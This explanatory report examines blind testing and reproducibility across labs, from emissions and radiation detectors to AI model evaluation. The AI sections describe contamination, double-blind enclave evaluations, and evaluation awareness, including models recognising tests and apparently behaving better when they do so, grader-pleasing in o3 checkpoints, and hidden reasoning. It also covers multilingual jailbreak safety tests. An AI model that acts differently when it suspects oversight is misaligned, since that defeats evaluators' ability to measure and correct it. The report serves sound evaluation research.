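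Road measurements vary with traffic, gradient, temperature and the driver, so a car may exceed a laboratory limit on the road even if its maker has not cheated. The third car, also a diesel, mostly met the limit on the same kinds of road, which made this explanation much less likely for the others. This result did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and the company at first offered technical explanations and a software update. Californian regulators tested updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next year for sale.

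Keeping the speed pattern secret would have helped only partly, because the software would still have recognised the test from the steering wheel. To blind a product in this sense, testers have to make the test resemble ordinary use in every way the product can detect, or measure the product in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it.

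### Fixed software: NIST's face recognition evaluations

Software is in some ways easier to test blind than a detector or a car, because a laboratory can run an exact copy on as many hidden items as it likes without wearing it out. NIST has tested face recognition algorithms this way for many years. Its current programme, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, runs continuously, so developers can submit new algorithms without waiting for the next round of testing.

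A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports that the photographs show the same person. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, the same trade-off as with a radiation detector's alarm. NIST therefore compares algorithms at thresholds that give them all the same rate of false matches.

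NIST publishes the programming interface, which specifies what the software will receive and what it must return. The developer writes an algorithm to fit it, compiles it into a library (a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read) and sends it to NIST in encrypted form. NIST uses its own computers to run the library on photographs that the developer never sees, drawn from government sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. This arrangement also lets the developer keep its source code and training data private.

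NIST also checks that the software is installed correctly. It supplies a few sample images, and the developer runs the algorithm on them and submits the output with the library. NIST then runs the library on the same images and compares the two outputs. If they differ, something has gone wrong in the installation, and the developer can correct it before the real test. The sample images give almost no indication of how the algorithm will score.

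A developer can learn about hidden images from its scores. If it submitted a new version every day and kept the changes that raised the score, it would gradually fit its algorithm to NIST's photographs. NIST therefore makes developers wait several months between submissions. Submitting many versions also gives a developer more chances at a lucky score, though this is a smaller problem. Among 20 equally good versions with independent random errors, the highest scorer would on average score about 1.9 standard errors above its true level. But NIST's collections are so large that the standard error is very small, and testing all the versions on the same photographs makes their errors less independent, which shrinks the advantage further.

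NIST names the developer of each algorithm and publishes the algorithm's speed and its error rates on different types of photograph. It has also reported how error rates vary with sex, age and country of birth. The public learned much less from ITRAP+10, whose summary identified instruments only by letter. However, NIST (2024) said that participants in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, could choose to remain anonymous. The public would still see every result.

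In the same answers, NIST says that it evaluates only the systems that owners submit and doesn't regard this as product testing. This is a limitation, because a developer might submit a prototype that it never sells, or one that is too slow or expensive for most customers. A police force that buys face recognition software because of a good NIST score still has to find out whether it is getting the algorithm that NIST tested. A laboratory that bought its radiation detectors in a shop would avoid this problem, but it would lose the maker's help with setting them up.

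### What blindness costs

That help can matter a good deal, because a maker who knows nothing about a test can't point out that the laboratory has installed the product wrongly, and the trial may then measure a bad configuration. Something similar apparently happened in ITRAP+10 to the detector that had no time to readjust between exposures. In Nevada, DNDO said it had the makers on site to ensure that their systems worked as designed throughout the test. They repaired equipment when the test director asked and checked the quality of the incoming data. Staff from a national laboratory did the same for the older monitors. This was a sensible precaution, since DNDO would have learned little about a design from a broken monitor. It became a problem because the makers had also seen most of the test materials.

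The usual remedy is to separate setup from scoring. The maker first configures the product on known items and confirms it is working. The tester then freezes the configuration and switches to items the maker has not seen. Sandia's test of the LifeGuard followed this order, with ten open trials before the 25 blind ones, and NIST's sample images serve the same purpose. DNDO's rehearsals could have done so if it had kept back a separate set of materials for the formal tests. Freezing the configuration matters as much as hiding the items, because otherwise the maker can keep adjusting the product as results come in.

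A laboratory with a small stock of test materials may have to choose between letting makers rehearse on realistic items and saving those items for the test. Officials from the Department of Energy and its laboratories asked DNDO to use more, and more difficult, masking materials, but DNDO refused because it could not obtain them before the certification deadline. Scarcity is less of a problem for NIST, which can set aside a few images and still have plenty left.

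Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. If a hidden photograph is labeled with the wrong name, an algorithm that correctly rejects the match will lose a point, and the developer can't look at the photograph and object. The tester therefore has to check its items more carefully than if outsiders could see them. Publishing everything would let outsiders find these mistakes, but it would also let makers prepare for the exact items.

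In most blind trials, the testers therefore publish the method but keep the items secret. The method includes the types of item, the conditions, the scoring rule and any pass mark. Makers can then design for the right task and dispute an unfair rule before the trial starts, and buyers can judge whether the task resembles their own. In the LifeGuard test, the operator knew the number of crates, their spacing and the distance from which he would scan, and only the order in the sealed schedule was secret. Five crates and 25 trials allow about 3 × 10¹⁷ orders, so he could not usefully rehearse.

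Concealing the test items works less well when they come from a short list. If a standard lists six radioactive sources and the laboratory conceals only which will come next, the maker can still tune an identification device to those six. The laboratory would have to draw some sources from a wider class, so that the maker does best by building a device that recognises the class. But a wider class is more likely to include sources that have little to do with what officers encounter at a border, and a good device may then fail for reasons that don't matter to buyers. A standards committee can reduce this risk by defining the class publicly and leaving only the selection to the laboratory.

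Hiding the test items also doesn't protect against a product that recognises the test method. The emissions test was public for good reasons, but this allowed Volkswagen's software to detect it. Regulators in the European Union and the United States responded by adding measurements on the road or under less predictable conditions. These measurements are harder to reproduce than those taken on rollers, so regulators have to allow for the extra variation when they set limits.

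## Blind trials of AI models

NIST keeps its face photographs away from developers so that nobody can tune an algorithm to them. Tests of language models need this protection even more, because a developer can tune a model to a test by accident. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. If test questions get into the training data, which evaluators call contamination, the model may answer them from memory.

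### How scores become inflated

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) in which contamination raised scores, especially when the training data held more of the test and when the model was larger. Frontier models are among the largest, so a leak probably raises their scores more than it would a small model's.

It is less clear how common leaks are. Trask and colleagues say that Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leakage in about half of the 31 models they examined. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of recent work, points out that the abstract of Xu's paper mentions only "substantial instances", and treats the one-half figure as Trask and colleagues' own reading.

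A developer without the test questions can also raise its score by training on similar ones. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of the site's data. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a separate test built from similar conversations when the mixture contained none of the site's data, and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but access to such data gives a developer a large advantage on this kind of test.

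Developers can also try many versions and publish the best score. According to MINT Research, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The best of so many scores is probably partly due to luck, as with repeated submissions to NIST's face recognition tests. Some variants may also have been better than others. That would be harmless if the company then released the winner, but Meta's leading entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Chatbot Arena hides the brand from its voters, but that did not prevent this problem.

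### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers never see. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider gives NIST a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. For example, a hospital with unpublished scans might find out which model reads them best without releasing the scans or building its own test laboratory.

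NIST began with three tasks and the results of one model. Its *AITE Overview* identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The scores below come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and lower is better on all three measures.

| Task | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Give the probability that an image shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
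| Human genome variant curation | Decide whether every genetic variant on a list is correct, given an image of the sequencing data | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Public safety event recognition | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

Oddly, Example Model 1 did worse on the genome test than random guessing would. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) defines the score as the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct list. A model that ignores the image and accepts a fraction q of the lists at random wrongly accepts q of the faulty lists and wrongly rejects 1 − q of the correct ones, so it scores (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5, whatever q is. Example Model 1 scored 0.56,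 about ten standard errors worse. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44.

NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, which could explain a score close to 0.5 but not one so clearly above it. The model may consistently misread some feature of the images, or the prompts or labels may contain a mistake. Outsiders can't check these explanations because the images are secret.

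The quantum dot score also needs a baseline. If NIST averages the squared errors over the three possible states, as is usual, a model that always gave each state a probability of one third would score about 0.22 on images with a clear-cut label. Example Model 1 would then have done slightly worse than that constant guess. Its public safety score looks much better, but the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower. NIST could still rank two models with similar scores if it compared their answers item by item, because both would have answered the same easy and hard items.

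AITE is at an early stage. NIST plans to accept a very limited number of outside tests and models in the first of four phases, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, with continuous growth in the fourth. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period began in August 2026. In mid-August the results page still listed only Example Model 1, and no later results seem to have appeared by early October.

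NIST intends to publish each eligible model's name with its scores and their uncertainties, so buyers would learn more than they did from ITRAP+10's anonymous results. But AITE isn't a joint trial, because one agency runs it. It also sets no pass marks, and participation is voluntary. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks, but says some generalisation might become possible once it has many more datasets and tasks.

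A company whose business depends on keeping its model weights secret may also be unwilling to hand them over, even to NIST. Developers of open models don't have this concern, since anyone can already download their weights. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government information that is sensitive but not classified.

### Keeping both the test and the model secret

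The alternative is to leave the model with its developer and send it the questions, but then a secret test may not stay secret for long. Anyone who tests a proprietary model through its developer's interface has to send the questions to the developer's computers, which receive them as readable text. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company Scale AI worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmful as well as useful applications. Scale's head of policy stressed that the models had never seen the questions. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

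Developers can promise in a contract not to store the questions, and many testers have relied on such promises. But accidents can still happen, and the tester usually can't check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on outside access has focused on the developer's security and overlooked the evaluator's. Instead of relying on a promise, the tester could ask for a copy of the weights. But Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

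In August 2026, five organisations announced a pilot of a third option, which they call double-blind evaluation. The term means that the developer can't see the test and the tester can't see the model's weights, which differs from its meaning in the LifeGuard test. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, ran one evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided the software, PySyft.

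Both evaluations took place in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

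Even with encryption, the enclave might be running a program that copies the prompts and sends them out, so the users need to know what software is inside. They find out through attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the operating system up to the application, the enclave computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The chip signs the list of hashes and sends it to both users.

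Each user then compares the hashes with the ones they expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can work out the expected hash independently. The user also sends a fresh random number, which the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The user sends data only if everything matches. The lowest layers, which run inside the processor, are closed, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

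This protects one user from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has two users who must also be protected from each other. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers and reports only which is larger. Each checks that the enclave is running that program and then enters the size of their fortune.

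The millionaires can read the whole program before they agree to it. But a developer may not want to show a tester all the code that runs its model, and the tester may want to hide how it analyses the answers. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. The hidden parts can call only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers, and none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The tester can then approve code it can't fully read, because the software has checked that the hidden parts can't pass on the prompts.

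To begin the evaluation, one party launches the enclave, which gives that party no special power except to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their encrypted code and data, and review each other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved. They also agree in advance who will receive the output. In this pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

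Besides preserving secrecy, the enclave lets a tester put the same questions to next year's model and compare the two results. Questions that have passed through a developer's interface can't safely be reused this way, because a later model may have trained on them. AVERI drew its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.

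### How far the pilot got

The pilot showed that the method can work, but the organisers published no scores, so readers can't judge from it how safe the model is. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work, so it still contained some Google code that outsiders couldn't inspect or restrict to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

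These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model under test. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here, AVERI had to trust the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, and to some extent Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true of the design but slightly stronger than what AVERI could verify. There is no sign that any prompts leaked, and even this imperfect setup gave AVERI more protection than a contract alone.

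Attestation also does not show whether the tested model is the one customers use. It identifies the software in the enclave, but the weights are secret, and a developer could in principle upload a more cautious version for the test. The tester could look for this by sending the same harmless, non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers. Any difference would need careful interpretation, since the public service may add its own instructions and filters.

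Google describes the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as frontier-class, but it does not meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of "frontier", because Google already had a stronger model in the same family a year before the pilot. When Flash-Lite became generally available in July 2025, Google presented it as the fastest and cheapest model in that family. It was still a real commercial product, which makes the pilot a considerable advance on the 2024 trial run by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI. The 2024 trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public dataset.

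The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computation at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements for that chip. Leading models need many chips, and they name encrypted clusters as the next step. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Standard contracts and approved code may reduce that time, but a developer that changes its software every few weeks would need some of its code reviewed again each time.

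This wasn't a joint trial either, although two bodies tested the same model. AVERI and the Singapore institute used different prompts for different purposes, so their results couldn't have confirmed or contradicted each other. Two institutes could run a joint trial with the same set-up if they agreed on one set of prompts and one scoring rule.

A test is valid if it measures what its users want to know, and keeping it secret, even in an enclave, doesn't ensure that. A secret set of biology questions may show reliably that a model knows the answers without showing whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, described how hard it is to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation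 at Stanford University, told NPR that the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools and then to several systems working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if the test uses a sequestered dataset or an enclave. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing, and the model may detect the signs of a test unprompted. For instance, a string of unrelated requests for dangerous information looks little like ordinary use.

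*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests. They scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

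Even imperfect recognition of tests, such as an AUC of 0.83, can badly distort a result. On simple statistical assumptions, a model with that score could recognise 75% of tests while mistaking 25% of real conversations for tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 4% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 1% of conversations, and users would see it in 3%. The test would understate the rate of misbehaviour by two thirds, and enlarging it would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

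This calculation assumes that recognising a test changes what the model does, which Needham and colleagues didn't measure. They asked the models directly whether a transcript was a test, and a model that can answer that question when asked may not consider it while it works. But the models they tested are now more than a year old, and their successors are probably at least as good at recognising tests.

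Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests and whether this changes its behaviour, and reported the results in the model's 2025 system card. An automated auditor put the model through many artificial scenarios, and in about 13% of the transcripts the model wrote that it might be in a test. The true rate could be higher, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Researchers then suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model misbehaved more often afterwards, which suggests that recognising tests had made it look better behaved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because altering a model's internal activity can have other effects.

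Training may also teach models to please graders, which would give them more reason to recognise when they are being graded. MINT Research describes a July 2026 paper in which Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Apollo fine-tuned these versions on invented documents to test whether they would follow the grader or the developer when the two wanted different things. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version followed the grader 40% of the time and a late one 87%. This is only one scenario, and the versions were not the finished product.

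Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by building scenarios from records of real use. They can also compare test results with the model's behavior in ordinary use. Realistic conditions are harder to reproduce, as they are in road tests of cars, and using real conversations raises privacy questions. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and report how often they find them, but this works only while models put such thoughts in writing. Apollo warns that a developer who sees bad reasoning and repeatedly retrains the model on better-looking examples may in effect train it to hide the reasoning.

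Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to examine the training run as well as the final model. MINT Research explains that Apollo expects some kinds of bad behaviour to appear partway through training and then become hidden before release. Evaluators would test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and check how the developer had responded to warning signs. This could catch problems that are hidden in the final model, but it requires far more access than a product trial, and the training data contains many of the developer's secrets.

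The enclave could also help if an advanced model tried to alter its own harness or weights during a test. Trask and colleagues speculate that the hashes would stop matching and the run would halt. This check would not detect a model that behaved well until the test was over.

### Judges who know which model answered

Many AI tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a reply is helpful or dangerous. Evaluators often give this job to another language model because it is cheap and fast. A brand name can sway the model's judgment, much as it can a human analyst's.

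In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts the three models had written. The judges saw each post with no author's name, the right name or a wrong one. The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's scores and the name "Gemini" to lower them, whichever model had written it. False names shifted the share of preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by up to 12. Newer judges may be biased in other directions, but removing the names takes almost no effort.

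That may not hide the author completely. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognise their own writing at better than chance, and that models better at this also favoured their own writing more. A joint trial could reduce the problem by using judge models from several developers and having people grade a sample of the same answers without names. AITE's first three tests avoid the problem because NIST scores the answers against existing labels, but that is harder to do when the answer is a ten-page plan for an experiment.

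## Whether different laboratories get the same result

If two laboratories test the same product and disagree, a buyer can't tell which result to believe. Some disagreement is normal, because even a single laboratory gets slightly different figures each time it runs a test. A joint trial therefore has to measure how much results vary within a laboratory and how much more they vary between laboratories.

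### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run the same test. Statisticians express both as variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation) and relate them like this:

σ_R² = σ_r² + σ_L²

Here σ_r² is the repeatability variance, σ_L² is the variance between the laboratories' long-run averages, and σ_R² is the reproducibility variance. For example, suppose three laboratories each measure the alarm time of the same radiation detector four times, and the limit is 2 seconds.

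| Laboratory | Time to alarm (seconds) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5, 1.7, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.7 |
| C | 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.2 |

The variance within each laboratory is about 0.027, a standard deviation of 0.16 seconds. The variance of the three laboratory means is 0.13, but this includes a little scatter from the individual timings. A mean of four timings has a quarter of their variance, about 0.007, and subtracting this leaves 0.123 for the variance between laboratories. The reproducibility variance is 0.027 + 0.123 = 0.15, a standard deviation of 0.39 seconds. Differences between the laboratories account for more than 80% of this variance.

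The detector meets the limit every time at A and B but misses it three times out of four at C. More readings at C wouldn't show whether the detector or the laboratory is at fault. The variance of a mean of n readings from one laboratory is σ_L² + σ_r²/n, and a larger n shrinks only the second term, which comes from variation between repeat readings. A hundred more timings would give a very precise average of about 2.2 seconds, but that average would still be too high if C starts its clock too early.

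### How many trials a verdict needs

Many tests end in success or failure instead of a measurement, and a few such results are weak evidence of a product's success rate. To claim with 95% confidence that a product succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester who sees no failures needs enough independent trials that a product with a success rate of exactly 90% would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. That takes 29 trials, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. A single failure raises the number to 46, and a claim of at least 99% takes 299 trials without a failure. A portal monitor that just met the ITRAP+10 mark of 59 alarms in 60 passes had shown, with the same 95% confidence, only that its detection rate was at least about 92%.

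AI tests that take hours often have far fewer trials. In 2026 UK AISI tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to attack from start to finish. One model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of a model) completed it in 6 of 10. The 95% intervals for these success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. They overlap a good deal, so the underlying success rate may not have doubled.

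Two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap, so comparing the results directly is better. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence for it.

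Ten attempts are enough for some purposes. One complete success shows that the model can carry out the attack, which may be all a security agency needs to know. Ten failures would be less informative, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Repeated attempts on one network also don't show how the model would do on a different one.

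### Proficiency tests and round robins

A laboratory can't discover its own bias by repeating its own test, so laboratories check one another. In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several laboratories items to measure and compares their results with the right answer, which the organiser usually already knows. The IAEA ran one in 2023 and 2024 for the services that measure the radiation exposure of workers handling treated water at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It covered whole-body dosemeters (devices that record how much radiation the wearer receives) first, then dosemeters for the hands, feet and eyes.

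Hranitzky (2023) describes a similar comparison for dosemeters left outdoors for months. A calibration laboratory exposed three dosemeters from each participating system to a reference dose of 150 microsieverts, and three more to 300. It knew these doses to within 4.3%. Like the LifeGuard test, the comparison was blind. The testers taking part had no prior information, so they couldn't adjust their readings towards the expected answer.

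Organisers often score a laboratory by dividing its error by the combined uncertainty:

Eₙ = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U_x and U_X are their stated uncertainties at roughly 95% confidence. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose a laboratory reports 330 microsieverts when the reference dose is 300 with an uncertainty of 12.9. If the laboratory claims an uncertainty of 10%, or 33, it scores 0.85 and passes. If it claims 5%, it scores 1.43 and fails with the same reading. A laboratory can therefore fail by overstating its precision as well as by being wrong.

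According to EPTIS, a database of proficiency tests, laboratories can use the comparisons run by the European dosimetry group EURADOS to show that they comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation to that standard is becoming more important in Europe, so laboratories have a practical reason to take part.

In a round robin, the same items travel from one laboratory to the next, and the organiser compares their results. The second phase of ITRAP+10 included round robins on the test methods for two of the nine classes of instrument, personal radiation detectors and hand-held identification devices, with reports published in 2017. Circulating the instruments was sensible because units of the same model had sometimes behaved very differently in the main campaign. If each laboratory had tested its own unit, nobody could have told a faulty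 unit from a faulty procedure.

Some differences remain in a round robin because laboratories normally use their own radioactive sources, which sometimes differed several-fold in strength in the main campaign. Laboratories have to correct for source strength or agree on the radiation field at the detector. New editions of the international standards for both classes appeared in 2017. This fits the aim of using comparisons to improve the standards, but the dates alone don't show which changes came from the round robin.

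### Three institutes test one model

The closest thing to a round robin for AI took place in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, with input from the other members of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network published the results as *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

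All three institutes ran two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes knew that both were probably too easy for leading models, but they wanted to compare procedures. The American institute also ran MMMLU, a test of knowledge in fourteen languages, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

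| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

(The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives.)

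On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing before answering. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's output and to the parser, the program that finds the final answer in the text. A correct solution can score zero if the limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning or the parser searches the wrong part of the text. After the institutes addressed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

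GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the correction equals about 83 questions. The uncertainties in the table match one standard error for a test of that size, so they account for chance in which questions the test contains but not for mistakes in the parser. The original gap between Singapore and the United States was about 13 times the American standard error. Anyone who saw only one institute's figure would have thought it far more reliable than it was.

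The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0 because they deliberately wrote different prompts. Their three scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty any of them reported. The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. If a standard had set the pass mark at 80%, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

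None of the SQuAD2.0 scores is obviously wrong. The British score shows what the model does with simple instructions, and the American score is closer to the best it can do. The institutes had not agreed on a single measurand, the exact quantity to be measured, so they would have disagreed even with flawless software. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network says that scoring should always be comparable, but it lets evaluators adapt their prompts to each model when measuring its best performance. Two laboratories that follow this advice may still get different results if one is better at prompting.

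The agreement on GSM8K also calls for some caution, because the institutes reached it after seeing each other's results, and people tend to look for mistakes until the figures match and then stop. There is no reason to doubt Singapore's correction, but 96.2% no longer independently confirms 96.4%. In a proficiency test, laboratories normally report before they learn anyone else's result. The institutes discussed a related precaution, registering their methods before testing.

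### Ten languages and many judges

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second joint testing exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the network's brochure, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives the number of participating countries as ten, but the reports on both exercises name only these nine participants, which do not include the United States.

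*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, but some languages had only part of the set.

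Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but they report the results for "Model A" and "Model B" without revealing which is which. They say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, which has 27 billion, but not the Mistral Large whose weights Mistral published in 2024, which has 123 billion. So it is not entirely clear which version of Mistral Large they tested, and another laboratory would need to know this to repeat the work.

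Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. People from the participating institutes and a third model then separately judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, the human judges found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

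The judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In another case, a prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

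Translation also affected the results. Canada's annotators judged Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to people from Hong Kong living in Canada. One prompt was meant to test misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian copyright in the poem expired in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Two laboratories could therefore use this prompt, receive the same answer, and both be right to score it differently.

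The design makes it hard to tell these causes apart. Most languages had few annotators, so if a model scores worse in Japanese than in French, the cause may be the translation or stricter Japanese annotators. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the answers. That is reassuring, but having several institutes judge the same answers would have been a stronger check.

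Singapore ran the tests three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to base the analysis on a single run. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. This was the part of the exercise most like a round robin, but the executive summary gives no figure for how closely their results matched Singapore's.

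### Agents

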